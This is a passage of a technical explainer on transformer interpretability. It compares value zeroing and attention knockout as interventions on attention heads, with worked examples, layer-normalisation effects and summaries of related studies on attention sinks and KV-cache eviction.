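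*The Hydra Effect* calls random donors probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a vector that the network produces. Li and Janson's results suggest that a natural vector can still distort the model's output if it comes from the wrong text. But they replaced the outputs of whole heads and MLPs, and the proportions could differ for a single value vector, which the head multiplies by *p*.

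Repeating the experiment with another replacement is a sensible precaution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reruns its main zeroing experiments with means. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero. Knockout is also equivalent to a replacement, since replacing *v* with the remaining average *m* makes the head output exactly *m*.

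### What layer normalisation does when the output shrinks

Value zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed, but layer normalisation can still scale up what remains. It divides the residual stream vector at each position by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. If the edit shortens the vector, S falls to S′, and the division enlarges everything else in the vector by a factor of S/S′.

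Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the consequence for a head in the last layer, where only the final normalisation follows. Here "token score" means the number that the model assigns to the correct next token before it computes probabilities:

change in token score = (S/S′ − 1)·(original token score) + (S/S′)·(change in the head's direct contribution)

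Suppose the original token score is 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. Without rescaling, removing the head would lower the score by 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. If S/S′ is 1.05, the score rises by about 0.23, so the head appears to have been lowering the score when it was actually raising it.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. The ratio was above 1 for every token when they zeroed the head's output, for 98.75% when they replaced it with a mean, and for 90.66% when they replaced it with an output from another text. Replacing the output with a mean therefore does not prevent the rescaling. They suggest the vector usually shrinks because a head's output tends to point the same way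 as the rest of the residual stream. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting that token.

They removed a head's whole output, whereas value zeroing removes only *p*·*v*. The rescaling should be slight when *p* is small. It matters most when the target holds much of the weight and has a value vector of ordinary size. The same mechanism applies in models that use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation found in the LLaMA family.

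BERT normalises immediately after attention, so the distance score already includes the effect of rescaling. The speech models normalise at the start of each block, so the shorter vector is not rescaled until the next block begins. A researcher can measure how much the rescaling matters by saving the normalisation factors from the untouched run and using them in the edited run. If value zeroing then lowers the answer's probability further than before, the rescaling had been offsetting part of the drop.

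## Calculating in advance how far the two results will differ

A researcher can predict the immediate effect of both cuts on a head from a single untouched run. The method is to subtract the untouched output, *p*·*v* + (1 − *p*)·*m*, from the result of each cut. Value zeroing leaves (1 − *p*)·*m* and knockout leaves *m*, so:

change from value zeroing = −*p*·*v*

change from knockout = *p*·(*m* − *v*) = −*p*·*v* + *p*·*m*

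Both methods remove the target's contribution, *p*·*v*. Knockout also adds *p*·*m*, so the two results differ by exactly that amount. The difference depends on the target's attention weight, *p*, and the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' values, *m*, but not on the target's own value, *v*.

Calculating *m* directly takes the values of all the other tokens in the row. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, use an equivalent formula that needs only the target's weight and value and the head's untouched output:

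change from knockout = *p* / (1 − *p*) · (output − *v*)

The two versions match because output − *v* equals (1 − *p*)·(*m* − *v*). *DropKV* is meant to save memory. A language model that writes one token at a time stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Deleting a token from this store removes it from every later softmax, so the deletion is a knockout for each later query. *PeekKV* (2026), another method for choosing which tokens to delete, derives the same change and notes that it is exact for any weight below 1. Its code keeps 1 − *p* at or above one millionth, since dividing by a smaller number could make the calculation unstable.

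### Knockout as a value replacement

As the previous section noted, a knockout within one head and one row is equivalent to replacing the target's value with *m*. Value zeroing replaces that value with zeros, so within that head and row the two methods differ only in the replacement value.

The replacement *m* differs for every query and every head, because each query has its own attention weights in each head. In the three-key head from the first section, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first key gives *m* = 0.6v₂ + 0.4v₃. A second query with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 would give 0.2v₂ + 0.8v₃. Overwriting the stored value vector once therefore can't reproduce a knockout for both queries. The researcher would have to add *p*·(*m* − *v*) to the head's output separately for each query.

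### When the two cuts have opposite effects

Vectors are hard to compare, so it helps to turn each one into a number. Suppose the rest of the network responds to the head's output in a fixed proportion. Each value vector then makes a fixed contribution, per unit of attention weight, to the answer's token score. Let these contributions be 1, 4 and 2 for the three keys. The untouched head adds 0.5·1 + 0.3·4 + 0.2·2 = 2.1 to the token score. For each possible target, the table lists the new total after each cut, with the change in brackets.

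| Target | Weight | Contribution | Remaining average | Value zeroing | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 (−0.5) | 3.2 (+1.1) |
| Key 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.29 | 0.9 (−1.2) | 1.29 (−0.81) |
| Key 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.125 | 1.7 (−0.4) | 2.125 (+0.025) |

For key 1, value zeroing lowers the total from 2.1 to 1.6, which suggests that the token helped the answer. Knockout raises it to 3.2, which suggests that the token hurt. The two results differ by 1.6, which equals *p*·*m* (0.5·3.2). They are compatible because the token added 0.5 to the total but also held half of the head's attention, which would have added 1.6 if it had gone to the other two keys.

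Let *a* be the target's contribution and *b* the contribution of the remaining average. Value zeroing changes the total by −*p*·*a*, and knockout changes it by *p*·(*b* − *a*). These changes have opposite signs exactly when *a* lies between zero and *b*, which means the target either helps less than the other tokens do on average or hurts less than they do. With *a* = −1 and *b* = −3, for example, value zeroing raises the token score and knockout lowers it. The weight *p* affects the size of both changes but not their signs.

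A researcher can check the condition without calculating *b*. The head's untouched total always lies between *a* and *b*, so it is enough to see whether *a* lies between zero and that total. Keys 1 and 3 contribute 1 and 2, both between zero and the total of 2.1, and the two cuts disagree on both keys. Key 2 contributes 4, which is outside that range, and the cuts agree on it.

This condition depends on where zero is. Suppose that every value vector in the head contains the same extra component, which lowers each contribution by 2. The contributions become −1, 2 and 0, and the total before any cut is 0.1. Knocking out key 1 still raises the total by 1.1, to 1.2, because the weights sum to one before and after the cut and the shared component passes through unchanged. Zeroing the value of key 1 raises the total by 0.5, to 0.6, whereas it lowered the total by 0.5 before, even though the differences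 between the tokens are the same. So when the two cuts have opposite effects, the cause can be a component that all the tokens share.

### A sink, a redundant token and a light token

A few extreme cases cover much of what happens in real attention rows.

| Target | Weight | Contribution | Remaining average | Untouched | Value zeroing | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink with a near-zero value | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
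| Redundant token | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Light token beside a large sink | 0.05 | 6 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Light token with no sink | 0.05 | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

When the target is a sink that holds 0.9 of the weight, knockout multiplies every other weight by ten and raises the head's contribution from 0.3 to 3, while value zeroing leaves it at 0.3. In the robot-control model in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, a marker at the start of the prompt is a sink of this kind. In one layer, the marker received 78% of the attention on average, and its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with 12.50 for a typical image token and 6.19 for a typical language token. In a row where the marker held exactly 78% of the weight, knockout would multiply the other weights by about 4.5.

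The redundant token shows the reverse pattern because its value equals the average of the others. Under knockout, the softmax redistributes its weight to the other tokens, and the output stays at 3. Value zeroing removes the token's contribution without replacing it, so the output falls to 1.8. A token can therefore supply 40% of a head's output and still show no knockout effect. Similarly, *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) states that when deleting tokens from memory, a token matters only if it gets a non-negligible share of attention and its value differs meaningfully from the head's current output. The attention weight alone can't identify such tokens. In a worked example in *CAOTE* (2025), an earlier method that uses the same deletion error, including the value vectors changes which token can be deleted with the least error.

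Knockout and value zeroing give nearly the same result when the target token has little weight and the sink has a lot. In the row from the section on knockout, the sink holds 0.80 of the weight, the target 0.05 and all other tokens 0.15. If the sink contributes nothing and the other tokens contribute 2 per unit of weight, value zeroing lowers the total by 0.30 and knockout lowers it by 0.28, because most of the freed weight goes to the sink.

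The two reductions agree when the remaining average is small compared with the target's contribution, commonly because a large sink has an empty value. The target's small weight does not explain the agreement. In the last row of the table, the target has the same weight and content, but the other tokens also hold the sink's share, and value zeroing lowers the total by 0.3 while knockout lowers it by only 0.2. A small *p* keeps both changes small in absolute terms, but it cancels out of their ratio, which is 1 − *b*/*a*.

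### Several target keys

The same formulas hold for a group of keys if *p* is their combined weight, *v* is the weighted average of their values and *m* is the weighted average of the remaining values. The two results still differ by *p*·*m*, but the effects of knocking out each key separately don't add up to the effect of knocking out the whole group.

In the three-key head, knocking out key 1 alone changes the total by +1.1, and knocking out key 2 alone changes it by −0.81. These changes sum to +0.29, but knocking out both keys together leaves only key 3 and a total of 2, a change of −0.1. The sum has the wrong sign because each separate knockout gives part of the freed weight to the other key. The effects of value zeroing add exactly within a head. Zeroing keys 1 and 2 separately removes 0.5 and 1.2, and zeroing both removes 1.7.

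This makes it hard to find the group of tokens whose deletion changes a head's output least. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method always finds the exact answer quickly. *DropKV* therefore scores each token as if it were the only one deleted, ignoring interactions. On groups small enough to check every possibility, the change from its choice was typically no more than 1.16 times the smallest possible change, and in 95% of cases no more than 1.43 times. The approximation worked well, but Zhang and colleagues drew the candidates from tokens with little attention, where little weight moves between targets. Knocking out a whole subject or a whole image can free far more weight, and a researcher should then calculate the joint effect directly.

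### A first-order estimate

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and a researcher may want to know what a knockout would do in every one of them for every word the model writes. *WISH* estimates these effects from gradients instead of performing the knockouts. Each gradient is the rate at which the answer's token score would rise if the head put slightly more weight on a given key. Because the later layers would complicate this calculation, the method computes the score from the residual stream just after the head's own layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and vocabulary matrix directly to that stream, a technique called the logit lens.

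The estimate starts from the exact change in every weight. Each blocked key loses all of its weight, and each remaining key gains *p*/(1 − *p*) times its old weight. Multiplying each change by that key's gradient *G* and adding everything up gives the estimated drop in the token score:

estimated drop = (sum of weight · *G* over the blocked keys) − *p*/(1 − *p*) · (sum of weight · *G* over the remaining keys)

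The part before the minus sign is the estimate for value zeroing, and the part after it is the effect of redistribution. In the example, the gradients are the contributions, 1, 4 and 2. Blocking key 1 removes 0.5·1 = 0.5 from the score. The weight of each other key grows by 0.5/0.5 = 1 times its old value, which adds 0.3·4 + 0.2·2 = 1.6. The estimated drop is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, so the score rises by 1.1, as in the table.

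*WISH* then rearranges the two parts into a shorter form. Let *Ḡ* be the average gradient over the whole row, weighted by attention:

estimated drop = (sum of weight · (*G* − *Ḡ*) over the blocked keys) / (1 − *p*)

For key 1, *Ḡ* is 2.1 and the estimate is again 0.5·(1 − 2.1)/0.5 = −1.1. Subtracting *Ḡ* is called centring. It accounts for redistribution because weight that leaves one key has to go to the others, so the effect depends on how the blocked key's gradient compares with those of the other keys in the row. If all three gradients were 3, moving weight between the keys would change nothing. The centred gradients would all be zero, which is correct for a knockout, while the uncentred formula would predict a drop of 0.5·3 = 1.5, which is correct only for value zeroing.

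Dividing by 1 − *p* corrects for how much attention weight is removed. Without the division, the formula gives the effect of a very small change in the target's attention score, scaled up as though the rate of response stayed constant. For key 1, the result would be −0.55, half of the true value. For a sink that holds 0.9 of the weight, it would be a tenth of the true value.

The weights in this calculation are exact, and the only approximation is treating the token score as a linear function of them. The three-key example is linear by construction, so the estimate is exact there. In a real model, the layer's MLP and the final normalisation make the response nonlinear.

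To rank heads, *WISH* blocks only the image tokens whose centred gradients are positive, which are the ones that support the word. If it blocked the whole image, a head that draws strong support from an object and equally strong opposition from the background could get a score near zero.

### How well the estimate ranks heads

The researchers compared the estimate with real knockouts in six models that combine images and text. They used the names of objects in captions the models wrote for PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. This gave them between 924 and 1,137 words per model. For each word, they blocked each head in turn, recomputed that head's layer and measured the drop in the early token score.

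The estimated and measured drops ranked the heads in almost the same order, with a median rank correlation within a word of 0.9994 to 0.9999, depending on the model. The sizes of the drops also matched closely, with median linear correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. A plausible reason is that a single head contributes little to the residual stream, so the response to knocking it out is nearly linear. *WISH* keeps only the highest-ranked heads for each word, and the sets chosen from the estimated and measured drops shared about 90% of their heads.

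The researchers also tested whether the selected heads matter for the model's final output. They blocked these heads from the whole image at once and measured the fall in the word's final log-probability. On PASCAL VOC it fell by 0.21 to 0.88, depending on the model, and it fell further on the captions described in the section on knockout. They then selected the same number of heads by five other criteria. The best of these produced, on average, 69% of the original selection's effect on PASCAL VOC and 66% on the other captions. Choosing the heads with the most attention to the image, or to the named object, produced at most 37%. The researchers did not test heads ranked by their exact effect on the final output, so the heads selected using the estimate could still be some way from the best possible choice.

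For a single word, exact knockouts took only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the estimate, because the researchers recomputed just one position in one layer for each head. In batches of 1,024 words, exact knockouts took 11 to 13 times as long.

### What the calculation leaves out

All these formulas describe what happens at the point of the cut. They treat the queries, keys and values as fixed, which is exact for a cut in a single layer. In a cut across several layers, the *p* and *m* saved from the untouched run are exact only for the first of those layers.

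*WISH* offers some evidence that the later layers matter. The method also uses the selected heads to draw a heat map of the image regions behind each word. Ranking heads by the measured drop in the early token score, instead of by the estimate, hardly changed how well these maps overlapped the named objects. Ranking them by the measured drop in the final log-probability reduced the overlap by 7.8 to 16.1 points. The two measured rankings must therefore differ substantially, even though both come from exact knockouts of single heads. The quality of a heat map does not settle which ranking is better, but the difference shows that a head's effect at its own layer is an imperfect guide to its effect on the output.

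Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, tested how accurate the prediction remains when many cuts happen together. They applied the exact knockout formula to every head and layer of Llama 3.1 8B, added up the changes and estimated how the model's next-token probabilities would shift. Their estimate ignores how later layers respond. They then deleted the tokens on tasks with long documents and measured the actual shifts. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual shifts was 0.77. It fell to 0.67 when they scored each deletion separately and added the scores, which fits the point that knockout effects do not add up. The correlation was 0.53 when they used the size of the change in the attention outputs, and 0.45 when they used a measure based on attention weights alone. The formula therefore predicts the shifts much better than the weights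 do, but much less accurately than in *WISH*, which found near-perfect agreement for one head at its own layer.

Cutting several heads in the *same* layer is easier to handle. The heads run in parallel and the model adds their outputs, so the total difference between the two cuts is the sum of each head's *p*·*m* after multiplication by that head's output matrix. These differences can cancel. If redistribution adds 1.6 to the token score in one head and subtracts 1.6 in another, value zeroing and knockout give the same total even though they disagree in both heads. Agreement across a whole layer therefore doesn't prove that redistribution was small in each head.

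The formulas also leave out the layer normalisation rescaling described in the previous section, and the two interventions can change this rescaling in opposite directions. Zeroing a value can shorten the residual stream vector, so normalisation enlarges the rest. Knocking out a sink can lengthen the vector by adding a full-strength average of the other tokens' values, so normalisation shrinks everything else.

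The answer's probability also depends on the scores of the other tokens. A knockout that raises the answer's score by 1.1 will still make the answer less likely if it raises the main competitor's score by 2. Calculating the contributions to the *difference* between the two scores avoids this problem, and every formula above works for that difference too.

For these reasons, a larger change at the head does not guarantee a larger change in the model's output. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, knocking out the sink changed the attention output almost twice as much on average as zeroing its value did, but changed the robot's final actions less.

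## Matching the intervention to the causal question

Value zeroing and knockout can give different results for the same connection, and both can be right, because each tests a different change to the untouched run. Value zeroing lets the token keep its attention weight but contribute nothing, while knockout removes the token's key from the attention row. The choice between them depends on which change the researcher wants to study.

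In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", let "by" be the query and "Beats" the target. A researcher might ask several questions about this connection:

| Question | Intervention | Other weights in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Does "by" need the content at "Beats", given the head's attention weights? | Value zeroing | Unchanged |
| Which part of that content matters? | Value replacement, using a donor text that differs only in that part | Unchanged |
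| What would the head do if the key at "Beats" could not compete for attention? | Knockout | All grow by the same factor |
| What would the model do if "Beats" had not been in the prompt? | Neither cut; run a different prompt | Computed afresh |
| Why does the head attend to "Beats"? | Neither cut; edit the queries or keys | Depends on the edit |

Neither cut shows what would happen without "Beats" in the prompt, because earlier layers may already have copied its information to "Music". A knockout comes close only if it blocks "Beats" from every other position, in every head of every layer. The other positions then compute what they would have computed on a shorter prompt, apart from a gap in the position numbering. Zeroing the value of "Beats" throughout the network does not have the same effect, because "Beats" still receives attention weight, which leaves less for the other tokens.

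### Changing one mechanism at a time

*Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an intervention as a "surgical" change. If an experimenter changes A to see whether it affects B, any resulting change in B must come about only through A. In the entry's example, a drug does nothing, but receiving treatment has a placebo effect. Giving patients the drug makes them recover more often, but through the placebo effect rather than the drug itself.

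Causal models make this precise by giving each variable a mechanism, a rule that determines its value from its direct causes. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on causal reasoning and machine learning, calls a system modular if an intervention can change one or a few mechanisms without changing the others. Variables whose mechanisms stay the same can still change, but only because their inputs do. For example, turning on a hose makes the grass wet without altering how grass responds to water. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which studies isolated interventions in language models, starts from the similar principle that changing one mechanism does not influence any other.

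Both interventions are modular in this sense. Value zeroing overrides one value vector before the head sums its output, and knockout overrides one attention score before the softmax. The later steps run as usual. Under knockout, the other weights grow because the softmax has a different input, not because the researcher edited them.

Knockout is harder to describe as an intervention on a single attention *weight*, because no weight in a row can change while all the others stay the same. Researchers in other fields face this problem with data made up of shares of a whole, such as the proportions of microbes in a sample. Lundborg and Pfister (2023), in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, point out that a hypothetical change to such data has to specify what happens to every share. One of their examples sets a share to zero and scales up the rest, which is what a knockout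 does to an attention row. Another moves all the shares towards equality.

The question "What is the effect of the attention weight on 'Beats'?" is incomplete until the researcher specifies where the weight would go instead. A knockout redistributes it to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, while the image experiment by Fan and colleagues moves it all to one token. Zeroing the weight after the softmax, without renormalising, avoids this choice but overrides the softmax, because the weights no longer sum to one.

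### Is redistribution a confound or part of the effect?

Suppose we want to know whether "by" uses the content stored at "Beats". A knockout removes that content, but it also amplifies whatever the head reads from "is" and "owned". If the answer's probability falls, the amplified content may be the cause. Redistribution is then a confound, like the placebo effect in the drug trial, because it lets the intervention affect the outcome other than through the content under study. A value edit prevents this within the edited layer.

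If the question is instead what the token's *key* does, redistribution is part of its effect. The key adds to the softmax sum, so it lowers the weight on every other token even if the token's value contributes nothing. This happens in the unmodified model, and value zeroing preserves it. The knockout estimate in *WISH* therefore includes redistribution.

The choice of intervention changed the result in Fesser and colleagues' experiments on image models. For attention sinks with near-zero values, zeroing the value had little effect on the model's final representations of the image, but removing attention to the sink disrupted them. Value zeroing alone would have suggested that the model did not depend on these tokens, when in fact it depended on them to absorb attention, though not for their content.

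Nutrition research has a similar pair of questions. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)* (2022) uses the example of carbohydrates and diabetes. A researcher can study the additive effect of eating more carbohydrates, where total energy intake rises, or the substitution effect, where people eat less of something else so that the total stays the same. Value zeroing is like cutting out carbohydrates without replacing them, while knockout is like cutting them out and eating proportionally more of everything else.

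The two diets give different effects of carbohydrates, and neither is the single correct one, but a researcher can easily estimate one while intending to estimate the other. Nutrition studies commonly adjust for total energy intake as if it were an ordinary confounder, and the paper explains that the adjusted estimate is a substitution effect. Treating a knockout as a test of content alone is the same kind of mistake.

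### Direct and total effects

A researcher also has to decide whether the measured effect should include the response of later layers. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that continue ordered sequences such as the days of the week, separates two measurements. To measure the *total effect*, the experimenter replaces a head's output at the head itself, so every later layer works from the altered residual stream. To measure the *direct effect*, the experimenter runs the model normally and replaces the head's contribution only at the end, so the later layers keep their original values. The *indirect effect* is whatever reaches the output through those layers.

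Both cuts measure a total effect when the researcher lets the model run to the end. To measure the direct effect instead, the researcher can add the change in the head's output, calculated as in the previous section, to the final residual stream of the untouched run. This direct effect is zero unless the query is the position that makes the prediction. For example, cutting the connection from "Music" to "Beats" has no direct effect on the prediction of the word after "by", because the change can reach "by" only through later attention.

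The total effect can be smaller than the direct effect. In experiments on a language model similar to DeepMind's Chinchilla, *The Hydra Effect* found that when an influential attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more and partly made up for the loss. Most other attention layers barely changed. Some later MLPs had been counteracting the removed layer and did so less once it was gone.

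The model may therefore have used the connection in the untouched run even if the total effect is small, because the rest of the network may compensate when the connection is blocked. The direct effect is more relevant for measuring how much the connection contributed to the original answer, although it misses any contribution that passes through later layers. In *Successor Heads*, the direct effect was the largest part of the total effect.

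### Freezing the attention weights in every layer

Value zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed only in the edited layer, so its total effect includes both the loss of content and any changes to attention weights in later layers.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, separated the two with a method they called pattern-preserving ablation. They were studying heads that continue repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a passage and the text later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head attends to "Sally" and makes it a more likely next word. To measure what a head contributes, they ran the model twice:

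1. Run the model normally and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use the saved weights.

In the second run, later heads compute new values from the altered residual stream but combine them with the original attention weights. In what Olsson and colleagues call a full ablation, the later heads' attention weights can change too.

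Freezing the attention weights also simplifies the mathematics, because it makes each head a linear operation. In a model without MLPs, a pattern-preserving ablation therefore subtracts from the final token scores every term that involves the removed head. This does not hold in ordinary language models, because their MLPs are nonlinear.

Olsson and colleagues used these ablations to study in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, almost all of this improvement appeared to come from induction heads. They did not run the ablations on their larger models.

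The same procedure can extend value zeroing to the whole network. The researcher zeroes the target's value and forces the saved weights in every layer, so the effect can come only from changes in content. Knockout needs an exception for the edited rows, because forcing the saved weights there would restore the blocked connection.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tried both full and pattern-preserving ablation. They were investigating why language models get better and then worse during training at predicting how long people take to read each word. To test whether particular heads were responsible, they removed heads one at a time from GPT-2 models with one or two layers and Pythia models with 6, 12 or 24 layers. They write that the two kinds of ablation "yield similar results", but give no figures for the comparison.

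The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that freezing makes little difference in general. The two ablations are identical for any head in a model's last layer, including every head in a one-layer model, because there are no later attention weights to freeze. Aoyama and Wilcox looked for correlations between how specialised a head was and the effect of removing it, but none survived correction for multiple tests. The two methods may have agreed partly because there was little systematic effect to find.

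### What frozen weights leave unexplained

An analysis with frozen attention weights can show what effect the content had under the original attention pattern, but it can't explain why the model attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Anthropic's earlier work on attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output. A feature is a recurring pattern in the network's internal vectors that researchers can often label with a concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The graphs treat the attention weights as constants so that the influences between features stay linear.

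For example, one prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off just after the next "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The attribution graph correctly shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War links the letter B in the list of options to the answer "B" without showing how the model selected that option. Value zeroing could likewise confirm that the model needed the content at "Sally", but not explain why the model attended to it.

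Kamath and colleagues address this with query-key attribution. Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, so if the researcher writes each residual stream vector as a sum of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = sum over all pairs of (strength of query feature · strength of key feature · how strongly the head matches them) + terms for biases and errors

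The largest terms show which features drew the head's attention. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", for example, two feature pairs contributed separately to the attention on "Sue". One matched "Mary" at the query with "token after 'Mary'" at the key, and the other matched the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle at the query with the same feature at the key.

To test the explanation for "Sally", Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key at "Sally" in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They used the edited key only to calculate the attention scores, so these heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The same edit would have had no effect if every attention weight had been frozen.

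They also found that when they froze the weights of the unedited heads, they could get the same result by editing fewer than half as many heads. They suggest that when some heads stop attending to a token, later heads compensate by starting to attend to it. Freezing made a substantial difference here, unlike in Aoyama and Wilcox's experiments.

In another example, the routing helps determine the answer. The model outputs "Yes" when the prompt is a question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The features that the heads read from "banana" did not clearly explain the difference, but they were carried by one group of heads when the colour fitted and by another when it did not. Replacing the "yellow" feature with the "red" one in the queries moved attention to "banana" from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

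Query-key attribution explains individual scores but not how they compete in the softmax. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those other scores but have no automatic way to find the important ones. Knockout tests this competition more directly because it shows what a head outputs when one of the competing scores is removed.

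### Where a model needs access, and what it receives

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) used score masking and replacement to ask two different questions about the same connection. They trained three small ten-layer transformers to convert numbers between bases. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, the model had to write the digit at that position, counting from zero on the right. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 at positions 0 and 1. The models answered 99.83% of held-out problems correctly.

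The standard formula for the task is to divide *N* by *B* to the power *D*, round down, and take the remainder after division by *B*. A linear readout recovered the result of the division from the model's vector at the *D* token with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This made it plausible that the model did the division there and passed the result to the positions where it writes the answer.

Darade and Thorat first asked where the answer positions needed access to the *D* token. They blocked that connection in different layers by setting its attention scores to minus one billion before the softmax, which is a knockout in practice. Numbering the layers from 0 to 9, the average accuracy was:

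| Blocked layers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| 0–9 | 32.06% |

The answer positions depended mainly on access in the early layers, especially layer 1. Blocking layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, so neither the lost content nor the redistributed weight mattered much there, unless their effects cancelled out. The large drops are harder to interpret because they show that access mattered, but not what the answer positions received. Darade and Thorat also acknowledge that removing a route can put the model in an unnatural state.

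They therefore left the connection open and, in every layer, replaced the *D* token's key and value with those from a donor problem, for the answer positions only. When the donor differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the models always gave the original answer. When it differed only in *D*, the models never gave the original answer and gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time.

If the connection had carried the result of the division, changing *N* or *B* should also have changed the answer. The connection evidently carried the digit position to the answer positions, even though the *D* token's vector also contained information about the division. Replacing the key and value in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and the original answer 25.11% of the time, so other layers also carried some of this information.

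This intervention replaced keys as well as values, so it could change the attention weights and was not strictly value replacement. The results for *N* and *B* still show that neither the content nor the routing transmitted a difference that affected the answer. For *D*, the donor's value could have supplied the new digit position, or the donor's key could have changed how much attention the answer positions gave to each token. Replacing only the value while holding the original weights fixed would distinguish these possibilities.

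## Tests on small models whose correct behaviour is known

Researchers who cut a connection in a trained language model rarely know in advance what a heavily attended token does, so if value zeroing and knockout disagree about it, they have no known answer to check against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes testing methods on models with a known explanation as one remedy. Fesser and colleagues did something close to this with two artificial tasks. They wrote the rule for the correct output, trained small transformers to follow it, then applied both value zeroing and knockout to the token that drew the most attention. For the knockout, they zeroed that token's weight after the softmax and renormalised the rest.

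Both tasks produce an attention sink, and the attention weights look alike, but the sink forms for different reasons. In one task, a head sometimes has to leave the residual stream unchanged, and the sink lets it place its attention weight without adding anything. Fesser and colleagues call this adaptive NOP, after the "no operation" instruction in computer code. In the other task, every position needs the same information, and the sink supplies it. They call this broadcast.

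### A head that sometimes has to do nothing

The model for this task is a single attention head with no MLP. Its input is a sequence of 32 vectors, each made of 64 random numbers with variance 1. Fesser and colleagues picked a fixed direction at random and split the vectors into two groups by how far each one points in that direction. For one group the output must equal the input, so the head has to add nothing. For the other group the output must be zero, so the head has to add the negative of the input. A permanently inactive head would fail on the second group, so the model has to learn when to use the head.

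The first token's input is the same in every example and its output does not count towards the error, so the model can use it as a sink. The error is the average squared difference between each output number and its target.

After training, the do-nothing queries gave the first token 99.29% of their attention on average, and the other queries gave it 1.22%. An even spread would give each token about 3%. After multiplication by the head's output matrix, the first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for an ordinary token.

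The table gives the results on 64 batches of 256 new sequences. The last two columns show the typical (root-mean-square) change in a single output number.

| Intervention on the first token | Error | Change, do-nothing queries | Change, other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
| Value zeroing | 0.0187 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Knockout | 0.1439 | 0.500 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary value in its place | 0.5001 | 0.979 | 0.081 |

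The model has one head, one layer and no MLP, so the formulas for a single head describe all of it, and readers can check these numbers by hand. Value zeroing changes the output by −*p*·*v*, a vector of length 0.993 · 0.063, or about 0.063. The typical change in each of its 64 components is 0.063/√64, or about 0.008, which matches the measured value. Value zeroing doesn't redistribute attention weight to the other positions, so the error barely changes.

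Knockout removes the same tiny contribution, but it also redistributes nearly all of the weight in the row. If *p* is exactly 0.9929, the remaining 0.0071 grows 141-fold, and a head that should add nothing adds a full-strength average of ordinary values. The knockout changes the output by *p*·(*m* − *v*), and since *v* is almost zero, nearly all of the change comes from the redistribution term, *p*·*m*. The output for do-nothing queries changes by 0.5, which squares to 0.25. If these make up half of all queries, as in the default version of the task, the error should rise by about 0.125, from 0.0187 to 0.144, which closely matches the measured error of 0.1439.

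Placing an ordinary token's value at the first position causes the largest change, even though the attention weights stay the same, because 99% of the attention now goes to a full-length vector. The formula predicts a change of 0.993 · 7.872/√64, or 0.977, and the measured change is 0.979. This is about twice the change from knockout because *m* averages several unrelated values, which partly cancel. An even average of four unrelated vectors is half as long as each of them, so knockout had roughly the same effect as sharing the freed weight equally among four tokens.

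Fesser and colleagues also replaced the first token's value with the one from another example. The output did not change, and could not have, because the first token's input is the same in every example.

The do-nothing queries rely almost completely on this connection, but a researcher who used only value zeroing would find no effect and might conclude that the model does not use it. The first token contains no information about the sequence, so it cannot pass any to the other tokens. A researcher who used only knockout might still conclude that it does, because the error grows nearly eightfold. Neither a null result from value zeroing nor a large effect from knockout can settle whether a model uses a connection to carry content.

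### Why softmax attention needs a sink for this

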